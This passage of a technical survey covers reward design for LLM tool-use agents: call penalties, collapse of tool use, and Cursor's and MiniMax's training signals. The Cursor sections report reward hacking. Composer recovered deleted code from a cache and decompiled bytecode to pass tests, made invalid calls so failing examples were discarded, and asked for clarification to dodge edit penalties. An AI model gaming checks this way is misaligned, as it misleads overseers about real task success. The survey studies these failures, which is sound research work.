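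The efficiency factor lies between 0.5 and 1.5, so every success scores at least 0.5 and every failure scores at most 1.5*b*. Keeping *b* below 1/3 ensures that every failure scores below every success. Ye and colleagues use at most 0.30, which caps failures at 0.45. A flat penalty of 0.02 per call does not guarantee this ordering, since a success with more than 50 calls would score below a failure with none.

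As with the progress reward, the guarantee applies to single attempts, not to averages. Suppose one agent always stops after 3 calls and succeeds half the time, while another uses 10 calls and succeeds 90% of the time. Suppose also that the budget is 5 calls, successful attempts find all the facts, and there is no partial credit. The agents' average rewards are then 0.60 and 0.56, so training would favour the less successful one. OTC-PO's reward can also favour a less successful agent. Wang, Qian and colleagues offer a proof that it preserves accuracy, but the proof is for an ideal model that answers every question correctly.

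CARE-PO also lets a user choose whether the model makes fewer or more tool calls. During training, most prompts carry a tag asking for low or high effort, and the reward uses a different γ for each. Near the budget, an extra call lowers the reward by 2.25 times as much under the low tag as under the high one. One trained model offers both settings, whereas OTC-PO needs a new training run to change the balance.

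### Why agents stop calling tools

Penalizing tool calls can train an agent to stop using its tools. Ye and colleagues saw this when they trained Qwen3.5-27B with their own implementation of OTC-PO. After step 300, the average fell to 0.01 calls per attempt. In a longer run, the model again stopped calling tools, and its success rate on the training tasks also fell. The 4B and 9B models did not collapse.

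They identify two causes. First, the reward encourages the model to skip searches, because skipping always avoids the penalty for a call and a guess is sometimes right. Second, GRPO makes the habit hard to reverse. Once every attempt in a group makes no calls, the penalty is the same for all of them, and if they all fail as well, the group produces no update.

CARE-PO addresses each cause. Penalizing missing facts removes the bonus for a correct guess, and a wrong answer without any calls scores 0. To keep the scores in a group from all being the same, the trainer adds the task's original successful trajectory to the eight new attempts. Suppose all eight make no calls and fail. A typical original trajectory, with 10 calls against a budget of 4, scores 0.55 and raises the group's average to 0.06. Subtracting that average gives each failure an advantage of −0.06 and the successful trajectory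 an advantage of +0.49, so the update makes searching more likely. When the agent's own attempts do better, the original trajectory falls below the average, and the trainer sets that trajectory's advantage to zero so that the model doesn't learn to avoid a path that worked.

Training with CARE-PO did not collapse at any model size. In the last fifth of training, the share of attempts without tool calls was 2.2% for the 4B model, 1.4% for the 9B model and 0.3% for the 27B model. It is less clear which part of the method prevented collapse. Ye and colleagues tested removing the penalty for missing facts only on the 9B model, where OTC-PO had not collapsed either. Without the penalty, calls rose from 3.42 to 4.00 per question and success barely changed. They did not test the added trajectory separately.

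Agents can also abandon their tools when there is no penalty for calling them. *ParaVT* (2026) trained agents that use tools to answer questions about videos. With ordinary GRPO and no penalty for calls, tool use fell from 2.5 calls per attempt to none by the seventh training step. Penalising attempts that skipped the tools kept the agents using them, but the agents still wrote much of their output in the wrong format.

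### Results by model size

The table shows percentage success rates on GAIA's 165 validation questions, with the average number of tool calls in brackets. All figures are averages of three runs. For the 27B model, the OTC-PO result comes from a version saved before the collapse.

| Model | Untrained | OTC-PO | CARE-PO, low effort | CARE-PO, high effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 27.5 (8.3) | 28.1 (4.1) | 31.9 (5.0) | 31.9 (7.6) |
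| Qwen3.5-9B | 40.2 (8.3) | 40.6 (5.0) | 39.8 (3.4) | 43.8 (4.4) |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 51.3 (10.7) | 52.1 (5.6) | 57.4 (5.2) | 54.7 (6.1) |

In five of the six CARE-PO results, the trained model succeeds more often and makes fewer calls than the untrained model. In the sixth, it matches the untrained model's success rate with 59% fewer calls. The high-effort setting always led to more calls, but it raised the success rate only for the 9B model, while the 27B model succeeded more often with low effort. The effort tag therefore controls the number of calls more reliably than the success rate.

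The untrained 9B model used all 20 of its allowed calls in 15.6% of attempts, and almost all of these ended with a wrong answer. Low-effort CARE-PO reduced that share to 1.4%, which accounts for 58.5% of the calls it saved. The judge classed 58% of the removed calls as repeats and 20% as uninformative, but 21% as necessary. Fewer calls also left the model with a shorter history to process at each step, which helped reduce the prompts and history it processed per question from 104,400 tokens to 34,600.

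Losing necessary calls matters more on simpler questions. Ye and colleagues also tested the models on four sets of questions that mostly require combining two facts. The 27B model's success rate did not change significantly. The 4B model's success rate held steady with low effort and improved significantly on three sets with high effort. The 9B model did worse on all four sets at both settings. On one of them, 2WikiMultihopQA, its success rate fell from 75.8% to 63.2% with low effort and to 70.4% with high effort.

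The 9B model cut its calls the most, to 23% of the untrained model's number with low effort, compared with 35% for the 27B model and 48% for the 4B model. On the Bamboogle set, it averaged half a call per question, so it must have answered at least half of the questions without searching. The training tasks may have encouraged this, since Ye and colleagues kept only those whose original trajectory used at least twice the budget. An agent trained to shorten such trajectories has few calls to remove when a question needs only two searches.

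The 4B model's success rate on 2WikiMultihopQA also fell after training with OTC-PO, from 66.0% to 52.0%. With the 9B model, however, OTC-PO beat CARE-PO on all four sets by the combined measure of success and calls that Ye and colleagues use. A fixed budget therefore did not always transfer better than a moving reference point.

### A gate for correct answers

*SlimSearcher* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also uses a moving reference point, the most efficient successful attempt in the current group. A wrong answer earns 0, and a correct one earns the product of a factor for calls and a similar factor for tokens. The factor for calls is 2/(1 + *e*<sup>δ</sup>), where δ is the relative excess over the reference attempt, so an agent that makes twice as many calls as the reference attempt gets a factor of 0.54.

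This formula is very sensitive to lucky guesses. If one attempt succeeds without any calls, the reference is zero, so the researchers add a tiny constant, such as 0.00000001, to avoid dividing by zero. But δ then becomes enormous for every attempt that made even one call, and a correct, well-researched answer receives almost no reward. In the same situation, OTC-PO would still give a correct answer with one call a reward of 0.87.

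*SlimSearcher* nevertheless worked well on long searches, where lucky guesses are presumably rare. Tongyi-DeepResearch, an open search agent, went from 20.6 calls to 10.6 on GAIA, while its accuracy rose from 68.2% to 70.9%. The agent still made 21.8 calls after initial fine-tuning on efficient successful trajectories, so the reduction came from the reinforcement learning that followed.

The team tested the parts of the reward on another model, Qwen3-30B. Without the requirement that the answer be correct, the agent averaged 0.07 tool calls on GAIA and its accuracy was 13.6%, compared with 69.9% with the full reward. This is a weak test of gating, because without the gate the agent was rewarded only for making few calls. A reward that added a term for making few calls to one for correctness would have been a fairer comparison.

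Removing the efficiency factors raised accuracy by 0.5 to 1.1 points on three of the four benchmarks but increased tool calls by 43% to 59%. On GAIA, removing them made attempts longer and lowered accuracy by 5.8 points. The factors therefore reduced calls with little or no loss of accuracy.

### Penalties that come too early

A gate doesn't help much if the agent has only just begun to succeed. Its few correct attempts may rely on calls that look wasteful, and penalising them could stop it from learning the task. *Learning When Not to Act*, from June 2026, therefore increases the penalty as the success rate rises. It multiplies the reward by

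$$d + (1-d)\,e^{-\beta(m-n)}$$

where *d* is the share of attempts in the group that failed, *m* the number of calls, *n* the fewest calls in a correct attempt, and β the strength of the penalty, normally 1. Take a correct attempt with two calls more than the cheapest. If 2 of 16 attempts succeed, it keeps 89% of its reward. If 14 succeed, it keeps only 24%.

The trainer also disables tools in at least two of the 16 attempts, which shows whether the model can answer the question without them. Ordinary training may never show this if the agent always searches.

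With Qwen2.5-7B, the adjusted penalty cut calls on HotpotQA from 3.49 to 1.99 and raised the answer score from 51.2 to 54.1. On the MATH benchmark, it barely changed the number of calls, and accuracy rose from 87.6% to 90.0%. These results support a penalty that adapts to difficulty, but they don't isolate the effect of timing, because the comparison removed the penalty entirely. A version with the full penalty from the first step would test the warning directly.

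### Leaving room for extra calls

A budget can also allow some extra calls. In *Synthesize and Reward*, Abdelaziz, Munawar and colleagues (2026) trained agents on 20 working services, such as a bank and an email system, whose state changes as the agent acts. They rewarded the agents for completing the steps of a reference solution. Since extra calls increase the chance of matching a step, they subtracted a penalty for excessive calls.

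The penalty starts only when the agent exceeds the reference number of calls by more than half. If the reference solution has 4 calls, the agent can make up to 6 without a penalty, while making 10 incurs a penalty of 0.05. Making fewer calls than the limit doesn't increase this part of the reward, so the penalty gives the agent no reason to abandon its tools.

The table shows results for Qwen3-4B trained without the slack or without any penalty. BFCL tests tool calls over several turns, τ²-bench tests customer-service conversations, and T-Eval tests tool-use skills separately.

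| Penalty | BFCL | τ²-bench | T-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above the budget with slack | 29.0 | 28.6 | 78.2 |
| Above the exact reference number | 22.4 | 25.5 | 78.6 |
| None | 25.0 | 28.5 | 76.5 |

Abdelaziz and colleagues credit the flexible budget with about nine points, which is the sum of the changes on three benchmarks (−6.6, −3.1 and +0.4), or an average of about three points per benchmark. Removing the penalty altogether lowered the combined score by less than six points, so a strict budget did more harm than having none.

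The size of the effect is uncertain. When the researchers generated the training data with a different model, Qwen3-4B's BFCL score fell 6.4 points, almost as much as it did without the slack. They describe the results of that change as within noise, so the same caution should apply to the nine points.

### Adding, multiplying and gating

The table shows how these penalties differ on the four attempts from the start of the report. It gives rewards, not advantages, and assumes that the reference solution has 5 calls. For CARE-PO, it also assumes that γ = 1 and *b* = 0.3, that B's four retries are exact repeats, that A, B and C found all the facts, and that D found none.

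| Penalty | A: succeeds, 5 calls | B: succeeds, 12 calls | C: near miss, 8 calls | D: fails at once, 3 calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 subtracted per call | 0.90 | 0.76 | −0.16 | −0.06 |
| Subtracted only above 8 calls | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0 | 0 |
| OTC-PO | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0 | 0 |
| *SlimSearcher*, calls only | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |
| CARE-PO | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.22 | 0 |

An additive penalty applies to failures as well as successes, so penalizing every call from the first ranks D above C. Penalizing only the calls beyond a generous budget avoids this here, although a long failure would still score below a short one. Additive penalties are also hard to tune. *Act Wisely* (Yan, Tong and colleagues, 2026) shows that when a group contains both successes and failures, dividing by the standard deviation gives a small penalty almost no influence, while a large one suppresses calls that the agent needs.

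OTC-PO and *SlimSearcher* multiply the reward by 0 when the answer is wrong. This already acts as a gate, so C and D get the same reward. Neither method provides a training signal from a group of failed attempts. CARE-PO does, because it gives partial credit for facts found in a failed attempt. That partial credit makes the bound on *b* necessary.

Yan and colleagues apply the gate to the advantages instead. They compute one advantage for correctness across the whole group and another for economy across only the correct attempts, then add the two losses with separate weights. A gets +1 from the second advantage, B gets −1, and C and D get nothing. If fewer than two attempts are correct, the economy term is zero, so it takes effect only as the agent starts to succeed. On questions about images, which the model could often answer without help, tool use fell from 98% to 2% and accuracy rose.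 But as with TFAS, separate normalisation can magnify trivial differences, so the weight on economy still has to be chosen carefully.

These studies used different models, tasks and tools, so their results are not a basis for ranking the three forms. The formulas give a clearer reason to prefer a gate, or a penalty that starts above a generous budget, to a penalty that starts with the first call. Neither choice deals with lucky guesses, because an agent that guesses correctly passes any gate and stays within any budget. Among these methods, only CARE-PO penalizes such an agent for the evidence it never collected. To do this, it needs a successful trajectory and a list of facts for every training task, as well as a model to check each attempt against the list.

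## Signals used to train two commercial agents

Most of the research above tests one signal at a time on public benchmarks, while companies that sell agents combine several signals and judge the product as a whole. Two such companies have described the rewards they used. They are Cursor, which makes a code editor and its agent model, Composer, and MiniMax, a Chinese AI company. Their accounts show which of the ideas above have reached commercial training, but not how much each one contributed.

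### Composer 2's length penalty

Cursor released Composer 2 in March 2026. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the company started from Kimi K2.5, an open model with about a trillion parameters, trained it further on code, and then applied reinforcement learning with the same tools the product offers. The trainer samples a group of attempts at each task. When an attempt's history outgrows the context window, the model summarizes it and continues. The final reward applies to every token the model wrote, including the summaries.

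Cursor wanted quick answers to easy requests and more thinking on hard ones. It therefore added a penalty to the reward that rises with effort but flattens out:

$$C(x) = \frac{(1+kx)^{1-q}-1}{k(1-q)}$$

Here *x* is a weighted sum of thinking tokens, tool-call tokens, tool-output tokens, final-message tokens, the number of tool calls and the number of turns. The constants *k* and *q* set the shape of the penalty curve. Each additional unit of *x* adds about (1 + *kx*)<sup>−*q*</sup> to the penalty, and this increase shrinks as *x* grows. With *q* = 0 the increase would be constant, and with *q* above 1 the total penalty cannot exceed 1/(*k*(*q* − 1)).

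Cursor doesn't publish its constants or weights, so the table uses invented values, *k* = 0.1 and *q* = 0.5, and *x* counts only tool calls. A trainer would scale the table's results down before subtracting them from a reward.

| Calls so far | Penalty so far | Added by five more calls |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.5 | 3.8 |
| 20 | 14.6 | 2.8 |
| 100 | 46.3 | 1.5 |

The penalty for five extra calls is two and a half times as large in a short attempt as in a long one. Cursor reasons that users notice extra effort more on a task that needs only a few calls than on one that needs hundreds. But the formula doesn't include an estimate of difficulty, so an agent that has already wasted 100 calls on an easy task also gets the smaller penalty for the next five. Under a per-task budget, as in CARE-PO, those five calls would incur the full penalty.

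The *Composer 2 Technical Report* doesn't mention a requirement that an attempt succeed before the penalty applies. If there is none, the penalty by itself favours giving up early, as a fixed penalty for each call does. Composer's other rewards may correct this.

The trainer subtracts the group's average reward but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. Cursor leaves out the division because it magnifies small differences in behaviour when all attempts are equally correct, which is the same problem Wang found with prediction rewards.

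Cursor found that length penalties helped the model learn efficient habits, such as making several tool calls in parallel. That fits the formula, because parallel calls reduce the number of turns even when the number of calls stays the same.

### Rewards for behaviour

Composer 2 was also trained with rewards for coding style and communication, and penalties for poor tool calls, such as adding items to a to-do list and leaving them unfinished. The agent could do this and still pass every test, so a reward based only on success would not discourage it.

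The team added further rewards when training produced new unwanted behaviors, such as writing long chains of reasoning in code comments or using no tool except the terminal. Cursor doesn't explain why the model wrote the comments. A larger penalty on thinking tokens than on edit tokens would encourage them, since the model would be penalized less for doing the same reasoning inside a file.

Cursor changed the environment as well as the reward. To teach the model to write precise tool calls, it made some tools check arguments more strictly in training, where they could reject sloppy calls that the product would accept.

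### A hint for one message

A penalty on the whole attempt does little to correct a single bad tool call. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, from May 2026, describes attempts that run to hundreds of thousands of tokens. In its example, the agent calls a tool that doesn't exist, gets the error "Tool not found", and then makes hundreds of valid calls, so the one mistake hardly changes the final reward.

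For Composer 2.5, Cursor added a signal that acts only on the faulty message:

1. The trainer selects a message in which the model could have done better, here the call to the missing tool.
2. It inserts a short hint into the context at that point, such as a reminder that lists the available tools.
3. It computes the model's token probabilities for that message with the hint present. These probabilities serve as the teacher.
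4. It trains the model, with the original context and no hint, towards the teacher's probabilities for that turn only. The main reward still applies to the whole attempt.

Cursor gives no formula, but the description corresponds to a loss of this form:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{reward}} + \lambda \sum_{t\,\in\,\text{chosen turn}} D\Big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid h_t),\; \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid h_t, \text{hint})\Big)$$

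*D* is a KL divergence, *h<sub>t</sub>* is the history before token *t*, and λ is a weight. Suppose the model gives the missing tool a probability of 70% and a suitable real tool 20%, and the hint changes these to 2% and 75%. The added term then pulls the model towards 2% and 75% when the hint is absent. The valid calls before and after this one get no such correction.

Cursor applies the idea behind SDPO to one turn of a long attempt. At least in this example, the hint avoids the danger of misleading hindsight, because an agent's prompt normally describes its tools already and the hint only draws attention to information that the model failed to use.

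Other hints could be riskier. Cursor also applied the method to behaviours ranging from coding style to communication, where no error message marks the faulty turn. It doesn't describe how it decided which messages were poor and what would have been better. As with SDPO, the method doesn't check whether following a hint improves the result. Only the main reward can counteract a wrong hint, and it provides a weak signal about any single message.

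The method doesn't repair a flawed outcome reward either. Composer 2.5 trained on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as Composer 2. In one type of task, an agent deletes a feature from a working codebase, and the model being trained has to rebuild it until the tests pass. The model once found a leftover type-checking cache and worked out its format to recover the signature of a deleted function. In another task, it decompiled Java bytecode to reconstruct a programming interface. The tests alone would have scored these cases as successes, but Cursor found them with monitoring agents.

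### Exploits in training on live users

Cursor also trains on its customers' sessions. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a training cycle that takes about five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current model, converts the users' responses into rewards, updates the model, checks it on test suites and releases it. Because the cycle is short, the model being trained is nearly the same as the one that produced the data.

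At first, the trainer discarded any example that contained an invalid tool call. Composer then learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because having the example discarded avoided the negative reward for failure. Jackson and colleagues fixed this by keeping the invalid calls as negative examples.

An update can cause this behaviour without rewarding a broken call. On a hard request, most valid responses lead to negative rewards, so training makes them less likely. The probability they lose shifts to other responses, including the broken call, which training never penalises.

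Discarding data is sometimes justified. Li and colleagues excluded attempts in which a container failed to start, because the agent did not cause those failures. But an invalid call is the agent's own action, so excluding it gives the agent a way to avoid being scored.

In the second exploit, Composer avoided penalties for risky code by asking the user for clarification instead of writing code. This worked because part of the reward depended on the edits it made. Asking is right when a request is ambiguous, but the reward never made it worthwhile to stop asking and start editing. The share of responses with edits fell sharply until Cursor noticed and changed the reward. Cursor has not published the new version.

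Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with in live training, because real users notice when they don't get what they need. They add that if the reward captures what users want, raising it must produce a better model. That condition is hard to meet. Both exploits arose in live training with real users, from gaps in how Cursor turned their responses into rewards, and monitoring exposed the second.

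Live training nevertheless seems to have improved the product. In a comparison on Composer 1.5 users, the updated model's edits stayed in the codebase 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and responses arrived 10.3% faster.

### How MiniMax's Forge assigns credit

MiniMax's *Forge* describes the system that trained the company's M2.5 model. It computes the advantage of step *t* in attempt *i* as

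$$\hat A_{i,t} = \sum_{p=t}^{T}\left(r_p^{\text{speed}} + r_p^{\text{perf}}\right) - B_i$$

The sum covers rewards for speed and performance from the current step to the last step, *T*, and *B<sub>i</sub>* is a baseline for the attempt. The company's technical report, *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), adds a third term and gives the reward at each step as

$$r_t = \alpha\, r_t^{\text{process}} + \beta\, r_t^{\text{speed}} + r_t^{\text{perf}}$$

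The process term is a step reward that penalises malformed tool calls and language mixing, and rewards well-structured reasoning. MiniMax doesn't publish the weights α and β.

Suppose a successful attempt earns 1 for its result and 0.2 for speed, both at the end, and loses 0.1 for a malformed call at turn 3. The baseline is 0.6.

| Turn | Action | Reward at this turn | Sum from this turn on | Advantage |
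|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | searches the repository | 0 | 1.1 | +0.5 |
| 2 | opens a file | 0 | 1.1 | +0.5 |
| 3 | writes a malformed call | −0.1 | 1.1 | +0.5 |
| 4 | repeats the call correctly | 0 | 1.2 | +0.6 |
| 5 | edits the file | 0 | 1.2 | +0.6 |
| 6 | submits | 1.2 | 1.2 | +0.6 |

The penalty is applied at turn 3, but it lowers the advantages of turns 1 and 2 by the same amount. The malformed call still has a positive advantage in this example, although over many attempts the penalty makes valid calls more likely. Cursor's hint applies directly to the faulty message, but someone has to supply the correction, whereas a program can detect a malformed call and subtract a fixed amount.

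### Time and the number of calls

MiniMax's speed reward depends on how long the whole attempt took compared with a reference time:

$$r^{\text{speed}} = h\left(\frac{T_{\text{completion}}}{T_{\text{baseline}}}\right)$$

The function *h* decreases as its input grows, so faster attempts earn more reward. The time is wall-clock time, including waits for tools and for sub-agents, which are agents that the main agent starts. MiniMax argues that users care about the wait and that two correct attempts can differ greatly in how long they take.

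Counting calls can miss this difference. Suppose every search takes 10 seconds, writing a message takes the model 5 seconds, and the reference time is 40 seconds.

| Plan | Calls | Turns | Time | Time relative to reference | Penalty at 0.02 per call |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four searches, one after another | 4 | 4 | 60 s | 1.50 | 0.08 |
| Four searches at once | 4 | 1 | 15 s | 0.38 | 0.08 |
| Six searches at once | 6 | 1 | 15 s | 0.38 | 0.12 |

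Penalising each call gives the first two plans the same total penalty, although one takes four times as long. A time reward strongly favours the parallel version, but it gives the last two plans the same reward even if the two extra searches are useless. Rewarding speed therefore encourages an agent to save time by using more resources. Composer 2's penalty falls between these approaches, since it counts both calls and turns.

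Tools also differ in how long they take, which a call count doesn't measure. Reading a file and running a ten-minute test suite each count as one call. A reward based on time would discourage the agent from running the suite needlessly, but it might also discourage a run that would have caught a bug.

Clock time is also noisy. A busy server can slow down a good attempt, and the reward would then penalise the agent for the delay. A reference time corrects for this only if it reflects similar conditions, and MiniMax doesn't describe how it sets the reference. It also doesn't mention requiring the attempt to succeed. Without that requirement, the speed reward could also encourage the agent to give up early.

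### Later models

Both companies have since moved to larger models. MiniMax released M3 in June 2026, having trained it with simulated developers who clarify requirements, give feedback and switch tasks within a session. Jackson and colleagues had argued for training on real users because simulated users always introduce some error. MiniMax released M3.1 Flash in October, with an announcement that covers speed, price and benchmark results but not training rewards.

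TechNode's *MiniMax launches M4 flagship model with million-token context and domestic chip support* (2026) reports that M4 followed in December, with 2.74 trillion parameters. MiniMax used 20% as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training, and trained specialist models in 28 domains before merging them. It kept CISPO, the update rule from M2.5, but the rewards may still have changed, because CISPO works with any advantages the trainer supplies. MiniMax's *Forge V2.0* (2026) describes the new training system as an increase in scale, to clusters of 10,000 accelerators.

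Cursor said in May that it was training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times as much compute. In June, soon after SpaceX announced that it would buy the company for $60 billion, Cursor presented a model with more than 1.5 trillion parameters, according to 机器之心's *刚被马斯克收购，Cursor掏出新模型* (2026).

### Gains without ablations

An ablation removes one part of a method and repeats the training to measure what that part contributed. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* reports several for the model's design, including its attention mechanism and the number of specialised subnetworks. Another deletes the agent's earlier reasoning from its history, and the results show that keeping the reasoning helps. None of the ablations removes the speed reward or the penalties for malformed calls. The report states that its step rewards substantially improve credit assignment, but gives no comparison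 to support this.

The *MiniMax-M2 Series* report notes that the largest gains between M2 and M2.7 came where MiniMax had added new kinds of training data. The score on BrowseComp, a benchmark of hard web searches, rose by 33.8 points, and the score on a set of machine-learning competitions rose by 26.6.

Cursor's results have the same limitation. Composer 2 scored 61.3% on the company's own benchmark, CursorBench, and Kimi K2.5 scored 36.0%, but the difference reflects the extra training on code as well as all the rewards. Cursor ran smaller experiments on other choices and found, for example, that training a 30-billion-parameter model on more code led to higher rewards later. It reports no such test of the length penalty or the behaviour rewards.

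Composer 2.5 combined the hints with harder tasks, far more synthetic data and longer training. Cursor lists it at 63.2% on CursorBench 3.1, with an average of 15,152 tokens and 37 steps per task. Claude Opus 4.8 at its highest setting scored 63.8% with 77,370 tokens and 60 steps, while GPT-5.5 at its high setting was closer to Composer 2.5 in token and step counts, scoring 62.6% with 13,329 tokens and 40 steps. A length penalty should reduce these counts, but the products differ in too many ways for the comparison to show the effect of one reward. Composer 2.5's score is also not directly comparable with Composer 2's 61.3%, which comes from an earlier version of the benchmark.

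The live comparison for Composer 1.5 is better controlled, because Cursor tested the two versions on users at the same time. But it still measures the effect of a whole update, so the faster responses could come from a reward for speed, fewer failed calls or shorter answers.

To isolate the effect of the hints, Cursor would have to train twice from the same checkpoint, with the same tasks and compute, and leave the hint term out of one run. The most direct measure would be how often each model calls a tool that doesn't exist, but the Composer 2.5 announcement does not include this rate.
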